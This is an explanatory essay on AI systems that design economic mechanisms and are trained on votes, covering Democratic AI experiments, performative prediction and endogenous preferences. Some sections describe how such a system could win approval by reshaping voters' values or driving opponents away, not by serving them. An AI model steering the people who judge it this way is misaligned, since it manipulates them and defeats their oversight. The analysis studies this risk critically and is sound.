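# AI mechanisms that reshape the preferences of the people voting on them

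## Voting on a mechanism that changes its voters

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions or reports into outcomes for them. Auctions, tax schedules, voting systems and formulas for dividing a shared fund are all mechanisms. Economists have long designed them by hand, but more recently researchers have trained AI systems to do it. Some of these systems are trained to design mechanisms that people will approve of, as measured by their votes, ratings or stated choices. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this work and describe most of it as proof of concept.

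A mechanism can change the people who vote on it. After a year under a new tax or a new way of sharing income, they may behave differently, believe different things or want different things, and some may have left. Economists call preferences endogenous when the institutions and experiences that people are judging have formed or changed those preferences. Approval seems a safe target because it leaves the judging to the people affected, but a mechanism can win a majority either by serving its voters or by changing them, and it is impossible to tell which from the vote total alone.

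In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four strangers played an online investment game for real money. In each round, players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew and then went back to the group. One "referee" divided the fund for ten rounds, and a second divided it for another ten. At least one of them used a rule designed by an AI system. Players got no description of either rule and could learn what it did only by playing under it. They then voted on which referee should run a further block of rounds.

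Exposure is the time people spend under a mechanism before judging it. In the investment game it lasted ten rounds for each rule; for a tax it might last a decade. Prior voters are the people entitled to judge, as they were before exposure. Exposed voters are the same people afterwards, or those of them who remain. Only exposed voters voted in the investment game, since prior voters would have had no basis for judging the rules.

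### The arithmetic of the shared fund

The game is a variant of the linear public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. In a simple version four players receive 10 coins each per round, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they pay into the fund by 1.6 and shares it equally. One coin paid in becomes 1.6 coins, of which a quarter, 0.4, returns to the giver. A player who pays in c coins, when the group as a whole pays in C, finishes the round with

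10 − c + 0.4 × C

If all four players pay in everything, each ends with 16 coins. If nobody pays, each keeps 10. If three pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the three end with 12 and the fourth with 22. A lone contributor ends with 4 while the others have 14. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 6 more coins by keeping all 10 than by paying them in, although the group does better when everyone pays. Living off other people's contributions is called free riding. Players soon learn that it earns them more, and Tacchetti and colleagues report that under equal sharing the fund tends to collapse within a few rounds.

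Suppose that only the sharing rule changes, so that each player gets back 1.6 times her own contribution. Contributing ten coins now yields 16 and keeping them yields 10, regardless of what anyone else does. A player who cares only about coins will contribute nothing under equal sharing and everything under the new rule. The new rule changes her behaviour and her belief about what pays, but not her preference for more coins over fewer.

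Behaviour is what a player does with her coins, and belief is what she expects of the other players and the referee. Preference is how she ranks outcomes, such as whether she would rather have 16 coins while everyone else has 16, or 22 while the others have 12. If she once chose the even split and now takes the 22, with the same figures in front of her and the same understanding of them, her preference has changed. A drop in her contributions or a change in her vote would not be enough to establish that.

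### Four reasons for a rise in approval

If few people approve of a rule in advance but many approve after exposure, one possible reason is that other people behave differently under it, which changes the outcomes. For example, when members of a group have drifted down to paying in 2 coins each under equal sharing, every member earns 11.2 coins a round. When everyone pays in 10 coins under the proportional rule, every member earns 16, so members could vote for that rule without any change in their tastes.

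Voters often fail to foresee such changes. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), participants voted between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would improve welfare. When the reform resembled a corrective tax, 27.5 per cent supported it. Support rose to 41.7 per cent when the reform also included priority incentives, which make a reform attractive even to people who misjudge how others will adjust, and to 70 per cent when it used priority incentives alone. Participants with biased beliefs accounted for most of the difference. Low support before a rule takes effect is therefore weak evidence that people would dislike its effects.

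Voters may also learn facts, including facts about themselves. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, give an example with 100 people. Forty work in an industry that a trade reform would help, and 60 work in one that it would hurt. If the reform passes, 20 of the 60 will move to the better industry. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, so 60 people stand to win. But none of the 60 in the weaker industry knows whether she will be among the 20 who move. Her expected result is (20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60, or about −0.067, so she votes no, and the reform fails by 40 votes to 60. If it is imposed anyway and people find out where they stand, it wins by 60 to 40, even though every voter is rational and nobody's preferences have changed.

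The historical cases follow the same pattern. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender. Voters can also learn that they were wrong to support a reform. In a companion example, everyone votes for a reform that leaves 70 of 100 people worse off, but they can repeal it once they have seen its effects. If voters reject a reform at the outset, they never find out whether they were wrong, which is a decent argument for trial periods.

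In *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment on the original article, Ciccone points out that workers in that model change industry in response to a reform, as well as learning from it. Once they have paid the cost of moving, they will vote to keep the reform, including some who would have voted against it had they known that cost at the start. Approval after exposure can thus be higher than it would have been in a prior vote by fully informed workers, because moving changes the workers' stake in the rule without changing their preferences.

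Third, voters may come to want different things. In a version of the investment game where one player starts each round much richer than the rest, long play under a rule that favours the poorer players might lead someone who cared only about her own coins to care how those players fare. She would then rank the rule's effects differently, even though she had learned nothing new about them and gained no more from the rule than before. The term "endogenous preferences" refers to this kind of change, which is by far the hardest to observe because people usually learn and adapt over the same period.

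Opponents may also leave. If 21 of 60 opponents move away, 40 supporters become a majority of the remaining 79 without persuading anyone. Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, name this strategy after James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston, who used wasteful redistribution to his poor Irish supporters and inflammatory speech to encourage richer residents to leave. Boston stagnated, but Curley kept winning. In their model, a mayor taxes one group and passes the money, less some waste, to his own. This raises his share of the vote if the taxed group moves away readily, people vote heavily along group lines and the waste is not too great. His supporters can also end up poorer, since their wages may fall once the others have gone. Easy departure thus makes the bad policy more attractive to the mayor, although economists often expect the threat of departure to discipline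 a bad government.

Even a short experiment can lose voters. In the investment game, Koster and colleagues removed players who twice failed to respond in time, replaced them with a program that responded randomly, and left those groups out of the analysis. This is a sensible precaution against bad data, but it also means the vote count excludes anyone who quit because they strongly disliked a rule.

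### One hundred voters

In a hypothetical example that combines three of these reasons, 40 of 100 people approve of a mechanism in advance. Then 5 opponents leave, 10 others learn that its downsides are smaller than they feared, and 7 more change what they value.

| Count | Approve | Voters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| After 5 opponents leave | 40 | 95 | 42.1% |
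| After 10 opponents learn about the costs | 50 | 95 | 52.6% |
| After 7 opponents come to value different things | 57 | 95 | 60% |
| Final count, with leavers counted as opposed | 57 | 100 | 57% |
| Final count, without the change of values | 50 | 95 | 52.6% |
| Final count, with both corrections | 50 | 100 | 50% |

A before-and-after poll would show approval rising from 40 to 60 per cent, the same swing as in the trade example, where no preferences changed. The mechanism still has a majority if either correction is made alone, but making both leaves it with exactly half.

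Which event creates the majority depends on the order in which the events happen, so none of them can be singled out as the one that "really" produced it. In the table's order, learning carries approval past half. If learning comes first, approval stands at 50 of 100, and whichever comes next, the departures or the change of values, creates the majority.

The case for accepting the later vote at face value is strongest for the ten who learned. They still want the same things but know more about how to get them, so their later vote corrects the earlier one, provided that what they learned is true. If the system that runs a mechanism also supplies the figures on its costs, someone else should check those figures.

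Checking facts does not help with the seven, who could agree with their former selves on every consequence of the mechanism and still vote the other way. Exposure may have shown them something worth caring about, or it may have worn down a reasonable objection. Deciding whether to count their approval means siding with the voters either as they were before exposure or as they are after it, and that choice needs a justification other than the vote count.

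As far as anyone knows, the five who left did not change their minds. Counting them as opposed preserves their last known view, which seems right if the mechanism drove them out but less obviously right if they left to take jobs elsewhere. The choice could change the result. Of the 55 opponents who stayed, 10 changed their vote when they learned the costs. If just one of the five would have done the same had they stayed, the corrected count would be 51 of 100, which restores the majority.

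The example leaves out changes in other people's behaviour. Suppose instead that the costs turned out low because neighbours had started paying their share. The ten opponents were then not mistaken beforehand, since the low costs did not exist until the mechanism produced them. Their approval counts in the mechanism's favour for as long as the neighbours keep paying, but it counts for less if the mechanism has also made the alternative worse. Ciccone's workers vote to keep a reform partly because they have already paid to adapt to it, so their votes are weak evidence that adopting it was wise.

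### Honest votes from changed voters

An older problem in mechanism design is that people misstate what they want when they vote or report their preferences. A buyer who values a painting at 100 will bid less than that in a sealed auction where the winner pays her own bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the buyer has reason to bid honestly, because bidding less than 100 gains her nothing. Against a rival bid of 80, she pays 80 whether she bids 100 or 90, but if she bids 70, she loses a painting worth 20 more to her than its price.

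Economists call a mechanism strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. In the definition that Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply to AI systems, the test compares what a person gets by reporting truthfully with what she would get by reporting anything else, and values both by her true preferences. In simplified form, for a mechanism M and a person whose true preferences are u,

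u(M(truth)) ≥ u(M(lie))

The same utility function u appears on both sides of the strategyproofness inequality. Outcomes are judged by this fixed u, and the only uncertainty is whether people will report it truthfully. When preferences are endogenous, u itself depends on the mechanism M. A strategyproof mechanism still elicits sincere reports, but of the preferences people have when they are asked, which M may already have changed.

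In the investment game, Koster and colleagues set the chance of playing on under a given referee equal to that referee's share of the four votes. Each vote therefore raised the chosen referee's chance by 25 percentage points, so voting for the referee she liked less could only hurt a player. This rule removes the incentive to vote strategically, but it has no bearing on whether ten rounds under a referee had changed the player's preferences.

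The problems can occur together when an AI system learns from the people it governs. Tacchetti and colleagues note that participants who know their behaviour will serve as training data may act strategically to sway the resulting policy. They add that if the designer and the players adapt at similar speeds, the rule will always fit how the players used to behave. This lag would remain even if the players were honest. Training on vote totals alone also rewards a system no more for informing its opponents than for changing their values or losing them, because a vote gained counts the same however it came about. Performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are judged on, describes this loop mathematically.

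Evidence on how people change under a mechanism comes from laboratory games in which players vote on the rules they play under, and from experiments in which people judge conversational AI after it has changed their views. Computer simulations test whether a system can benefit from changing the people who rate it, and field studies compare support for policies and digital systems before and after people experience them.

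## Theory: retraining a mechanism on votes it has influenced

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters to the likely winner or rouse the other side. Suppose a candidate gets 40 per cent of the vote plus three-tenths of the share forecasters announce. A forecast of 50 per cent would then produce 55, but a forecast of about 57.1 would produce 57.1. As long as the result changes continuously with the forecast, at least one possible forecast must be correct. If the result jumps, there may be none. For example, if the candidate gets 45 per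 cent after any forecast above 50 and 55 per cent after any other, every forecast is wrong.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A bank that uses a model to predict who will default charges risky-looking customers more, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on data the model has helped to produce. A designer who keeps adjusting a mechanism to people's votes is in the same position. One example is HCMD-zero, an AI system that revises its sharing rule as people vote on it.

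### The voters each policy produces

In a simple model, a policy is a single number x between 0 and 4, such as a tax rate in some unit. Each voter has an ideal point, the value of x she likes best, and her dissatisfaction is the squared distance between that point and the policy in force. A voter with an ideal point of 3 has a dissatisfaction of 4 when x = 1 and of 1 when x = 2.

At the start the policy is 0. The voters' ideal points have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. After exposure to policy x the figures are

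mean = 1 + 0.5x

variance = 4 − 0.5x

Higher policies thus pull ideal points upwards and closer together. Perdomo and colleagues use the term "distribution map" for a rule that assigns a population to each policy, and write it D(x). Here D(0) is the prior voters and D(x) is the voters exposed to policy x.

The map records how the population differs after exposure, but not why, so a shift in D(x) doesn't prove that anyone's preferences changed. Suppose that 60 prior voters have an ideal point of −1 and 60 have an ideal point of 3, giving the required mean of 1 and variance of 4. Under policy 2 the mean should be 2 and the variance 3. Both camps could have shifted upwards, to about 0.27 and 3.73. But if 40 of the 60 low voters leave and nobody else changes, the remaining 20 and 60 also have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3. Average dissatisfaction is the same in both cases, so a designer who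 looks only at that average would respond identically.

For a population with mean m and variance v, average dissatisfaction with policy x is

(m − x)² + v

The best policy for any fixed population is therefore its mean ideal point. Prior voters do best under policy 1. But once policy 1 is in force, the mean becomes 1.5, so a designer who keeps surveying the voters and updating the policy will move to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, approaching 2. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. A designer already at 2 has no reason to move, because policy 2 produces voters whose mean ideal point is 2. Policy 2 is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best response to the population it produces.

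A designer who understood the whole map could instead judge each policy on the voters it would itself produce. This gives the policy's performative risk:

PR(x) = (1 + 0.5x − x)² + 4 − 0.5x = 5 − 1.5x + 0.25x²

The lowest value is at x = 3, which makes policy 3 performatively optimal.

| Policy | Mean and variance of the voters it produces | Dissatisfaction of prior voters | Dissatisfaction of exposed voters |
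|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 (best for prior voters) | 1.5 and 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 (optimal) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 8 | 2.75 |

Policy 3 is above even the mean ideal point of the voters under it, which is 2.5. This overshoot adds 0.25 to the loss, but these voters are more alike than those under policy 2, which lowers the loss by 0.5. If a designer adopted policy 3 and then resumed retraining, the policy would drift back down to 2.

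### Why retraining settles down

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. One is the sensitivity, ε, which is the most the population can change per unit of change in policy. Perdomo and colleagues measure the population's change with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that ideal points would have to travel to turn one population into the other. If every voter in the example moves in the same direction, that average equals the shift in the mean, so ε = 0.5.

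The other two quantities describe the dissatisfaction curve. Smoothness, β, is the most the curve's slope can change when either the voter's ideal point or the policy moves by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is the least the slope must rise when the policy increases by one unit, which ensures that the curve has a single lowest point. For squared distance, the slope is 2(x − z), where x is the policy and z is the voter's ideal point, so β and γ both equal 2.

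Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable policy whenever

ε < γ / β

In the proof, a one-unit change in policy moves the population by at most ε. This shifts the slope of average dissatisfaction at the previous best policy, which was zero, by at most εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of policy, the designer has to move the policy by at most εβ/γ to bring the slope back to zero. When that ratio is below 1, each step is smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion, so the policy converges to a single point. In the example the ratio is 0.5, so the condition holds, and the distance from the stable policy goes from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

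Every assumption is necessary, and Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for dropping each one. If voters followed the policy x one for one, so that their mean was 1 + x, retraining would take the policy from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on without settling, given an unlimited range of policies. Without strong convexity, the policy can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly people respond to it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the policy a little at a time can also fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β.

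Voters whose preferences don't respond to the policy help retraining converge. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), only part of the data responds to the model, and the convergence ratio shrinks in proportion to that part. If some voters' ideal points move by 1.5 for each unit of policy, retraining on those voters alone would diverge. If they are mixed equally with voters whose mean stays at 1, the ratio falls to 0.75 and retraining converges, but to a policy of 4.

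### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into a learning part, which is the current population's dissatisfaction with a policy, and a steering part, which is the change in dissatisfaction that comes from altering that population. Starting from the prior voters, policy 1 scores 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, policy 2 scores 5 − 2 = 3, and policy 3 scores 8 − 5.25 = 2.75. Policy 3 is the worst for the original voters, but it has the lowest total risk because it changes them the most.

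The original paper has a similar example, in which a forecaster predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the score she gives it. With a basic bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the right score would be 0.2 without feedback. With feedback, the stable score is 0.25 and the optimal score is 0.33. The optimal score is higher because raising the score makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

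There is a limit to how far apart the stable and optimal policies can be. Perdomo and colleagues put it at

2 × L × ε / γ

where L is the most that a voter's dissatisfaction can change when her ideal point moves by one unit. Moving away from the stable policy makes things worse for that policy's own voters, by at least γ/2 times the square of the distance. The move pays only if the change in the voters makes up for this, and that change can save at most L × ε times the distance. In the example, policy 3 would raise the dissatisfaction of policy 2's voters from 3 to 4, and the change in the voters then lowers it to 2.75.

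The limit can be too wide to be useful. For squared distance, L is finite only if ideal points stay within some range. If no ideal point is ever more than 5 from a policy on offer, L is 10 and the limit is 5, which is more than the entire range of policies, while the true gap is 1.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable policy can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin, even when the loss is strongly convex. In a hypothetical town, for example, running the library at level x costs x²/2 and gives residents a benefit of z × x, where z, the value they put on the library, is always 0.75 times the level they are used to. When they are used to level 1, the benefit is 0.75 and the cost 0.5, a net gain of 0.25. While residents still value the library that much, level 0.75 would bring a gain of 0.28, so the town cuts to that level.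 Residents then value the library less, the gain falls to 0.14, and the next survey supports another cut. Judged by the latest survey, each cut looks like an improvement, but the library shrinks towards nothing, the worst level between 0 and 1.

No survey taken at a stable point would reveal the problem, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A designer at policy 2 finds that her voters want 2 on average, and she has no sign that 3 would score better or that the original voters wanted 1. To find the optimal policy, she would need to know what voters would want under policies nobody has tried. Most research has therefore focused on stability, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the conditions for finding an optimum as much stricter.

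One shortcut is to assume a shape for the map. After observing voters under policies 0 and 1, a designer who believes that their mean and variance follow straight lines can calculate that policy 3 is optimal. But if the variance stops falling at policy 2, policy 3 will score 3.25 instead of 2.75, and policy 2 would have been better.

In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would mean deploying many models and waiting, perhaps for years, to see how people respond to each. Most experiments instead add an assumed response to an ordinary dataset. The theorems are proven, but the value of ε for a real electorate is not yet known.

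### What happens to the prior voters

Neither solution protects the prior voters, because neither definition contains a term for them. In the example, the stable policy leaves them with a dissatisfaction of 5, no better than the policy they started with, and the optimal policy leaves them with 8. The convergence condition does not limit the harm. Suppose that the mean is 1 + 0.9x, the variance stays at 4 and policies have no upper limit. Retraining still converges, but to a policy of 10. Voters whose preferences it has shaped have a dissatisfaction of 4, while the prior voters would have one of 85.

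As with the hundred voters, how much weight to give these figures depends on whether the ideal points moved because voters learned something, left or changed their values.

A designer can make the objective count prior voters again by adding their dissatisfaction to it. With equal weight on prior and exposed voters, the best policy in the original example is 1.4, which leaves prior voters with a dissatisfaction of 4.16 and exposed voters with 3.39. Equal weights are arbitrary, though, and optimisation cannot determine which voters ought to count.

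### Populations with a memory

In the basic theory, the population depends only on the policy in force, so if the designer returned to policy 0, the voters would go back to exactly how they were under it. This is unrealistic for people who have lived under a tax for ten years. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which derives the next population from both the policy and the current population.

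In one of their models, a fixed share of the population responds in each round. If that share is half, retraining in the voting example gives 1, 1.25, 1.44 and 1.58. It still ends at 2 but takes longer, because the remaining distance falls by a quarter each round instead of a half.

The delay matters more if the designer adopts policy 3 at once and holds it. Average dissatisfaction starts at 8, falls to 5.375 after one round and 4.06 after two, and approaches 2.75. A satisfaction survey after one round would make policy 3 look worse than policy 0, under which average dissatisfaction was 5. Yet returning to policy 0 at that point would give the same voters an average dissatisfaction of 6.875. A one-round trial could therefore be judged a failure if the organisers compare ratings over time, or a success if they ask voters which policy they would now choose.

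Memory also makes convergence harder to guarantee. In place of ε < γ/β, Brown and colleagues require

ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

where ε now limits the influence of the previous population as well as that of the policy. For squared distance this means a sensitivity below 0.5, where the basic theory allows anything below 1. They give a case in which the next mean is 1 plus ε times the current mean plus ε times the policy. The designer sets the policy equal to the current mean, so the same movement enters twice. At ε = 0.6 each step is 1.2 times as long as the last, and retraining never settles. The condition is sufficient without always being necessary: the population in which half the voters respond each round has a sensitivity of exactly 0.5, and there retraining converges anyway.

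Some people also hear about a new rule sooner than others. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the same 18,357 people. One group responded to the lender's current model, and the other two responded to the models from one and two rounds earlier. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest. The difference was 2.09 per cent if the lender waited for everyone to catch up before retraining, and in both cases it later disappeared. Brown and colleagues assumed how applicants would respond, so these figures illustrate how a delay can create an advantage but don't estimate its size in practice.

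All of this assumes that the effects of past policies fade. Brown and colleagues require a population under a fixed policy to settle into the same state wherever it started. Ciccone's workers do not fit that assumption because they have already paid to change industry. When past policies have permanent effects, the same policy can produce different voters depending on what came before it, and an optimal policy may not be definable. Brown and colleagues suggest reading their guarantees as conditional statements, since an institution has no clear way to verify how its population responds.

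### How far a designer can push

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how much a firm could change the people who use its service. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that any action open to the firm would cause. In the voting example, the data are ideal points. The most extreme action, policy 4, moves them by 2 on average, so the designer's performative power is 2.

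Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with power P can gain at most 4 × L × P by anticipating how people will respond instead of fitting its model to existing data. In the voting example, this bound is 80, while the actual gain is 1 (3.75 under policy 1 minus 2.75 under policy 3). The bound is loose, but it implies that a designer with no power gains nothing by trying to steer.

They also examine what determines a firm's power in a model where people put money or effort into changing their own features to get a favourable decision. Nobody will put in more than the service is worth to her over the next best alternative, so good alternatives limit the firm's power. Tailoring decisions to each individual increases that power. When two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any power in equilibrium, although this result assumes that users switch for the slightest advantage.

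Competition between designers lowers the policy chosen in the voting example. Suppose that each voter responds to one of several designers, picked at random, and that every designer wants to minimise average dissatisfaction across the whole population. A single designer chooses 3, two competing designers each choose 2.33, and ten each choose 2.05. As the number of designers grows, the policy approaches 2. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that the equilibrium approaches a stable point when there are many small firms, and that firms choose an optimal point if they collude. Competition therefore removes the incentive to steer, but the policy never returns to the 1 that voters originally wanted, however many designers there are.

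Alternatives protect people less when those who leave also lose their vote, as in Curley's Boston. Performative power is defined over a fixed set of people, so it can include the effect of these departures, but only if the investigator keeps counting those who left and treats leaving as a change. A platform that measured only the average change among its remaining users could drive out its critics and appear to have had no effect on anyone.

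Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating a real platform's power through experiments on display position. If swapping the top two items changes what people click on, the size of that effect sets a minimum for the platform's power over consumption, provided that one viewer's display does not affect another viewer's choices. Clicks measure behaviour, so these experiments do not show whether people's preferences changed.

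### Majority votes

Average dissatisfaction changes gradually as voters' preferences change, but the result of a majority vote can jump. When each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to her ideal point, the median ideal point beats every alternative. Suppose 51 of 101 voters have an ideal point of −1 and the other 50 have an ideal point of 3, so the median is −1. If one voter moves from −1 to 3, the median jumps by 4, although the mean moves by only about 0.04. If that voter tires of whatever policy is in force, the majority will switch back and forth forever, even though the other 100 voters never change their minds.

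The sensitivity of this population is about 0.01, far below any threshold in the convergence theorem. The theorem doesn't apply, though, because the voting rule chooses the median, which minimises absolute distance instead of squared distance. The absolute-distance curve has a kink and straight sides, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. Choosing the winner by lottery, with chances equal to vote shares as in the investment game, would soften the jump, because the swing voter among the 101 would shift the odds by about one percentage point.

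People's responses can also jump when the policy changes slightly. Perdomo and colleagues describe a population that wants 0 when the policy is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. Retraining makes the policy alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable policy exists. Institutions create such jumps whenever they act on a cutoff, for example by giving extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below it.

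Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get round the obstacle by letting the designer randomise. The designer runs a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight, and then picks at random among all the policies it has tried. The resulting mixture is approximately stable, however abruptly the population responds. A stable single policy may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

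For the population that flips at one half, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, is enough to make the policy converge. Starting from 0, and assuming that people want 1 when the policy is exactly one half, the policies run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and approach one half. One half is also the optimal policy here, but in general a stable mixture is not guaranteed to be optimal, and it does no more for prior voters than a single stable policy does.

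The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. With squared distance, the remaining instability shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. With absolute distance, the case closest to a majority vote, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. An online game could run a hundred rounds in an afternoon, but a tax voted on every four years would need 400 years.

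## Theory: whose preferences count when an institution changes them

Performative prediction describes where a policy ends up once it changes its voters, but the designer still has to decide whose dissatisfaction to reduce. Economists long avoided that decision by assuming that institutions don't change what people want. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, compares the way most economists still treated preferences to Thomas Hobbes's image of men who sprang out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms, with no dealings with one another. He argues that markets and other economic institutions help shape the wants of the people they serve.

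### How institutions shape wants

Bowles describes five ways institutions change preferences. One is framing, where people choose differently from the same options depending on whether a market-like process produced them. Another is motivation, since people like to feel competent and in control of what they do, and rewards can strengthen or weaken that feeling. Institutions also affect who deals with whom, and for how long. Honesty benefits people more when they trade with neighbours for years than when they meet strangers once, so a norm of honesty is more likely to spread among the neighbours.

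Work is a fourth channel. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The last channel is upbringing. In a comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies, how a society made its living was a good predictor of whether it raised children to comply or to assert themselves.

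Bowles defines preferences more broadly than a ranking of outcomes. He includes any lasting reason for behaviour, such as a habit or a way of seeing a choice. To count as a preference rather than a response to incentives, the reason must stay with the person in situations unlike the one that produced it. Karasek's workers come close to meeting that test, because the change at work also showed up outside work. But a worker who has learned that speaking up gets nowhere may stop going to political meetings while still wanting the same results from politics.

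An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer has a similar gap. Groups of five played eight rounds of a public goods game. In some groups, a random assignment of payoffs made it in each player's interest to contribute everything, while the others played the standard game. All the groups then played seven rounds of the standard game. Among players allowed to talk, those who had started under the random-payoff rule contributed less than those who had known only the standard game, and they said in questionnaires that fairness guided them less. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that a rule which makes good behaviour profitable gives people no practice in ethical reasoning. But the other groups had also spent eight rounds learning whom they could trust in the standard game, so different beliefs could explain the difference in contributions. Different beliefs are a harder explanation to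 apply to the questionnaire answers, though these record what players thought had guided them, not how they ranked outcomes.

Bowles says that little of the evidence for the five channels would convince a confirmed sceptic, but he still thinks the overall case for endogenous preferences is strong. That case does not depend on long exposure. In one set of experiments he cites, less than four hours of work on assigned tasks changed people's stated views about family and other subjects the tasks did not cover.

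### A measuring rod that stretches

Welfare economics judges policies by how well they satisfy people's own preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, says that judging policies by preferences that change is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

Suppose a tram line would cost 100 and residents would together pay 60 to have it built. The line fails a cost-benefit test. The city builds it anyway, and ten years later the residents would pay 140 to keep it. If this is because they have come to enjoy a busy street life they used to dislike, both figures are correct, and the result of the test depends on the year in which it is done.

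In a 1977 article, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that everyone has the same fixed preferences, and that differences in behaviour come from differences in prices, incomes and experience. On this account, someone who grows fond of opera has built up a skill that lets her get more from each performance, while her underlying taste for musical enjoyment has stayed the same. The tram riders could be described the same way, which would make their preferences constant in theory, but the city would still have to choose between the 60 and the 140.

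Von Weizsäcker instead looks for a "law of motion" that describes how preferences change. Such a law would make it possible to judge progress, just as a rod that stretches can still measure a table if the user knows how it stretches.

### A cycle of approved changes

The project would fail if preferences changed in certain ways. In von Weizsäcker's example, a person ranks three options, which could be three rules for sharing a fund, and her ranking depends on the rule she has been living under.

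| Rule she lives under | Her ranking, best first | Change she approves |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A, C | A to B |
| B | C, B, A | B to C |
| C | A, C, B | C to A |

Each of her three rankings is consistent. Yet after three changes, all of which she approved, she is back under rule A with the preferences she started with. If each change costs one coin, she is three coins poorer. A designer who asked her only about the latest change would record every change as a success.

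A single person with fixed preferences cannot be led round in a circle like this, because if she ranks B above A and C above B, she must rank C above A. But majority votes can go round the same circle even when no voter changes her mind. If three voters each hold one of the three rankings in the table, two prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. A circle in the vote totals is therefore not evidence of endogenous preferences unless someone has tracked how individuals rank the options.

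### Ruling the cycle out

Von Weizsäcker proposes as a law that preferences are adaptive, meaning that they lean towards whatever a person has. If someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. The law also allows someone to prefer whichever city she lives in, but it excludes someone who always wants to be in the other city. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls this last person's preferences anti-adaptive. She could approve of moving back and forth for the rest of her life.

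Adaptiveness rules out cycles of two steps, but not longer ones. The person in the table has adaptive preferences: she wants B while under A and still ranks B above A once she has it, and the same is true of the other two changes. To rule out cycles like hers, von Weizsäcker needs further assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, so that a slight change in the options or in the person never reverses a strict preference. More of every good must always be better. Any two different sets of preferences must also be "regular", which means that if a curve joining equally good options under one set meets such a curve under the other, the curves either coincide or meet only at that point. With more than two goods, he also assumes that if approved changes lead from one basket of goods to another through a third, some mixture of the starting and final baskets could replace the third and shorten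 the route.

Under these assumptions he proves that no sequence of approved changes can return to its start. The proof is long, but he offers a short one for a special case, in which a person gets the most out of each option when her preferences have adapted to it. Write u with a subscript A for her satisfaction as judged by the preferences she forms under A, and so on. Then

u_A(A) < u_A(B) ≤ u_B(B) < u_B(C) ≤ u_C(C)

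Each approved change raises her satisfaction, and adapting to the change never lowers it. So she cannot return to A, where her satisfaction was lowest.

The short proof compares a person's satisfaction before and after her preferences change, and von Weizsäcker wrote in 2005 that such comparisons have no economic meaning. The long proof avoids them, but its assumptions suit baskets of goods, whose quantities can vary smoothly and of which people generally want more. A designer can blend two sharing rules, but one rule cannot contain more of everything than another, and a constitution either includes a right of appeal or does not. The 2013 model also assumes that preferences respond only to a person's own past consumption, whereas a mechanism that governs a group changes what her neighbours do and say.

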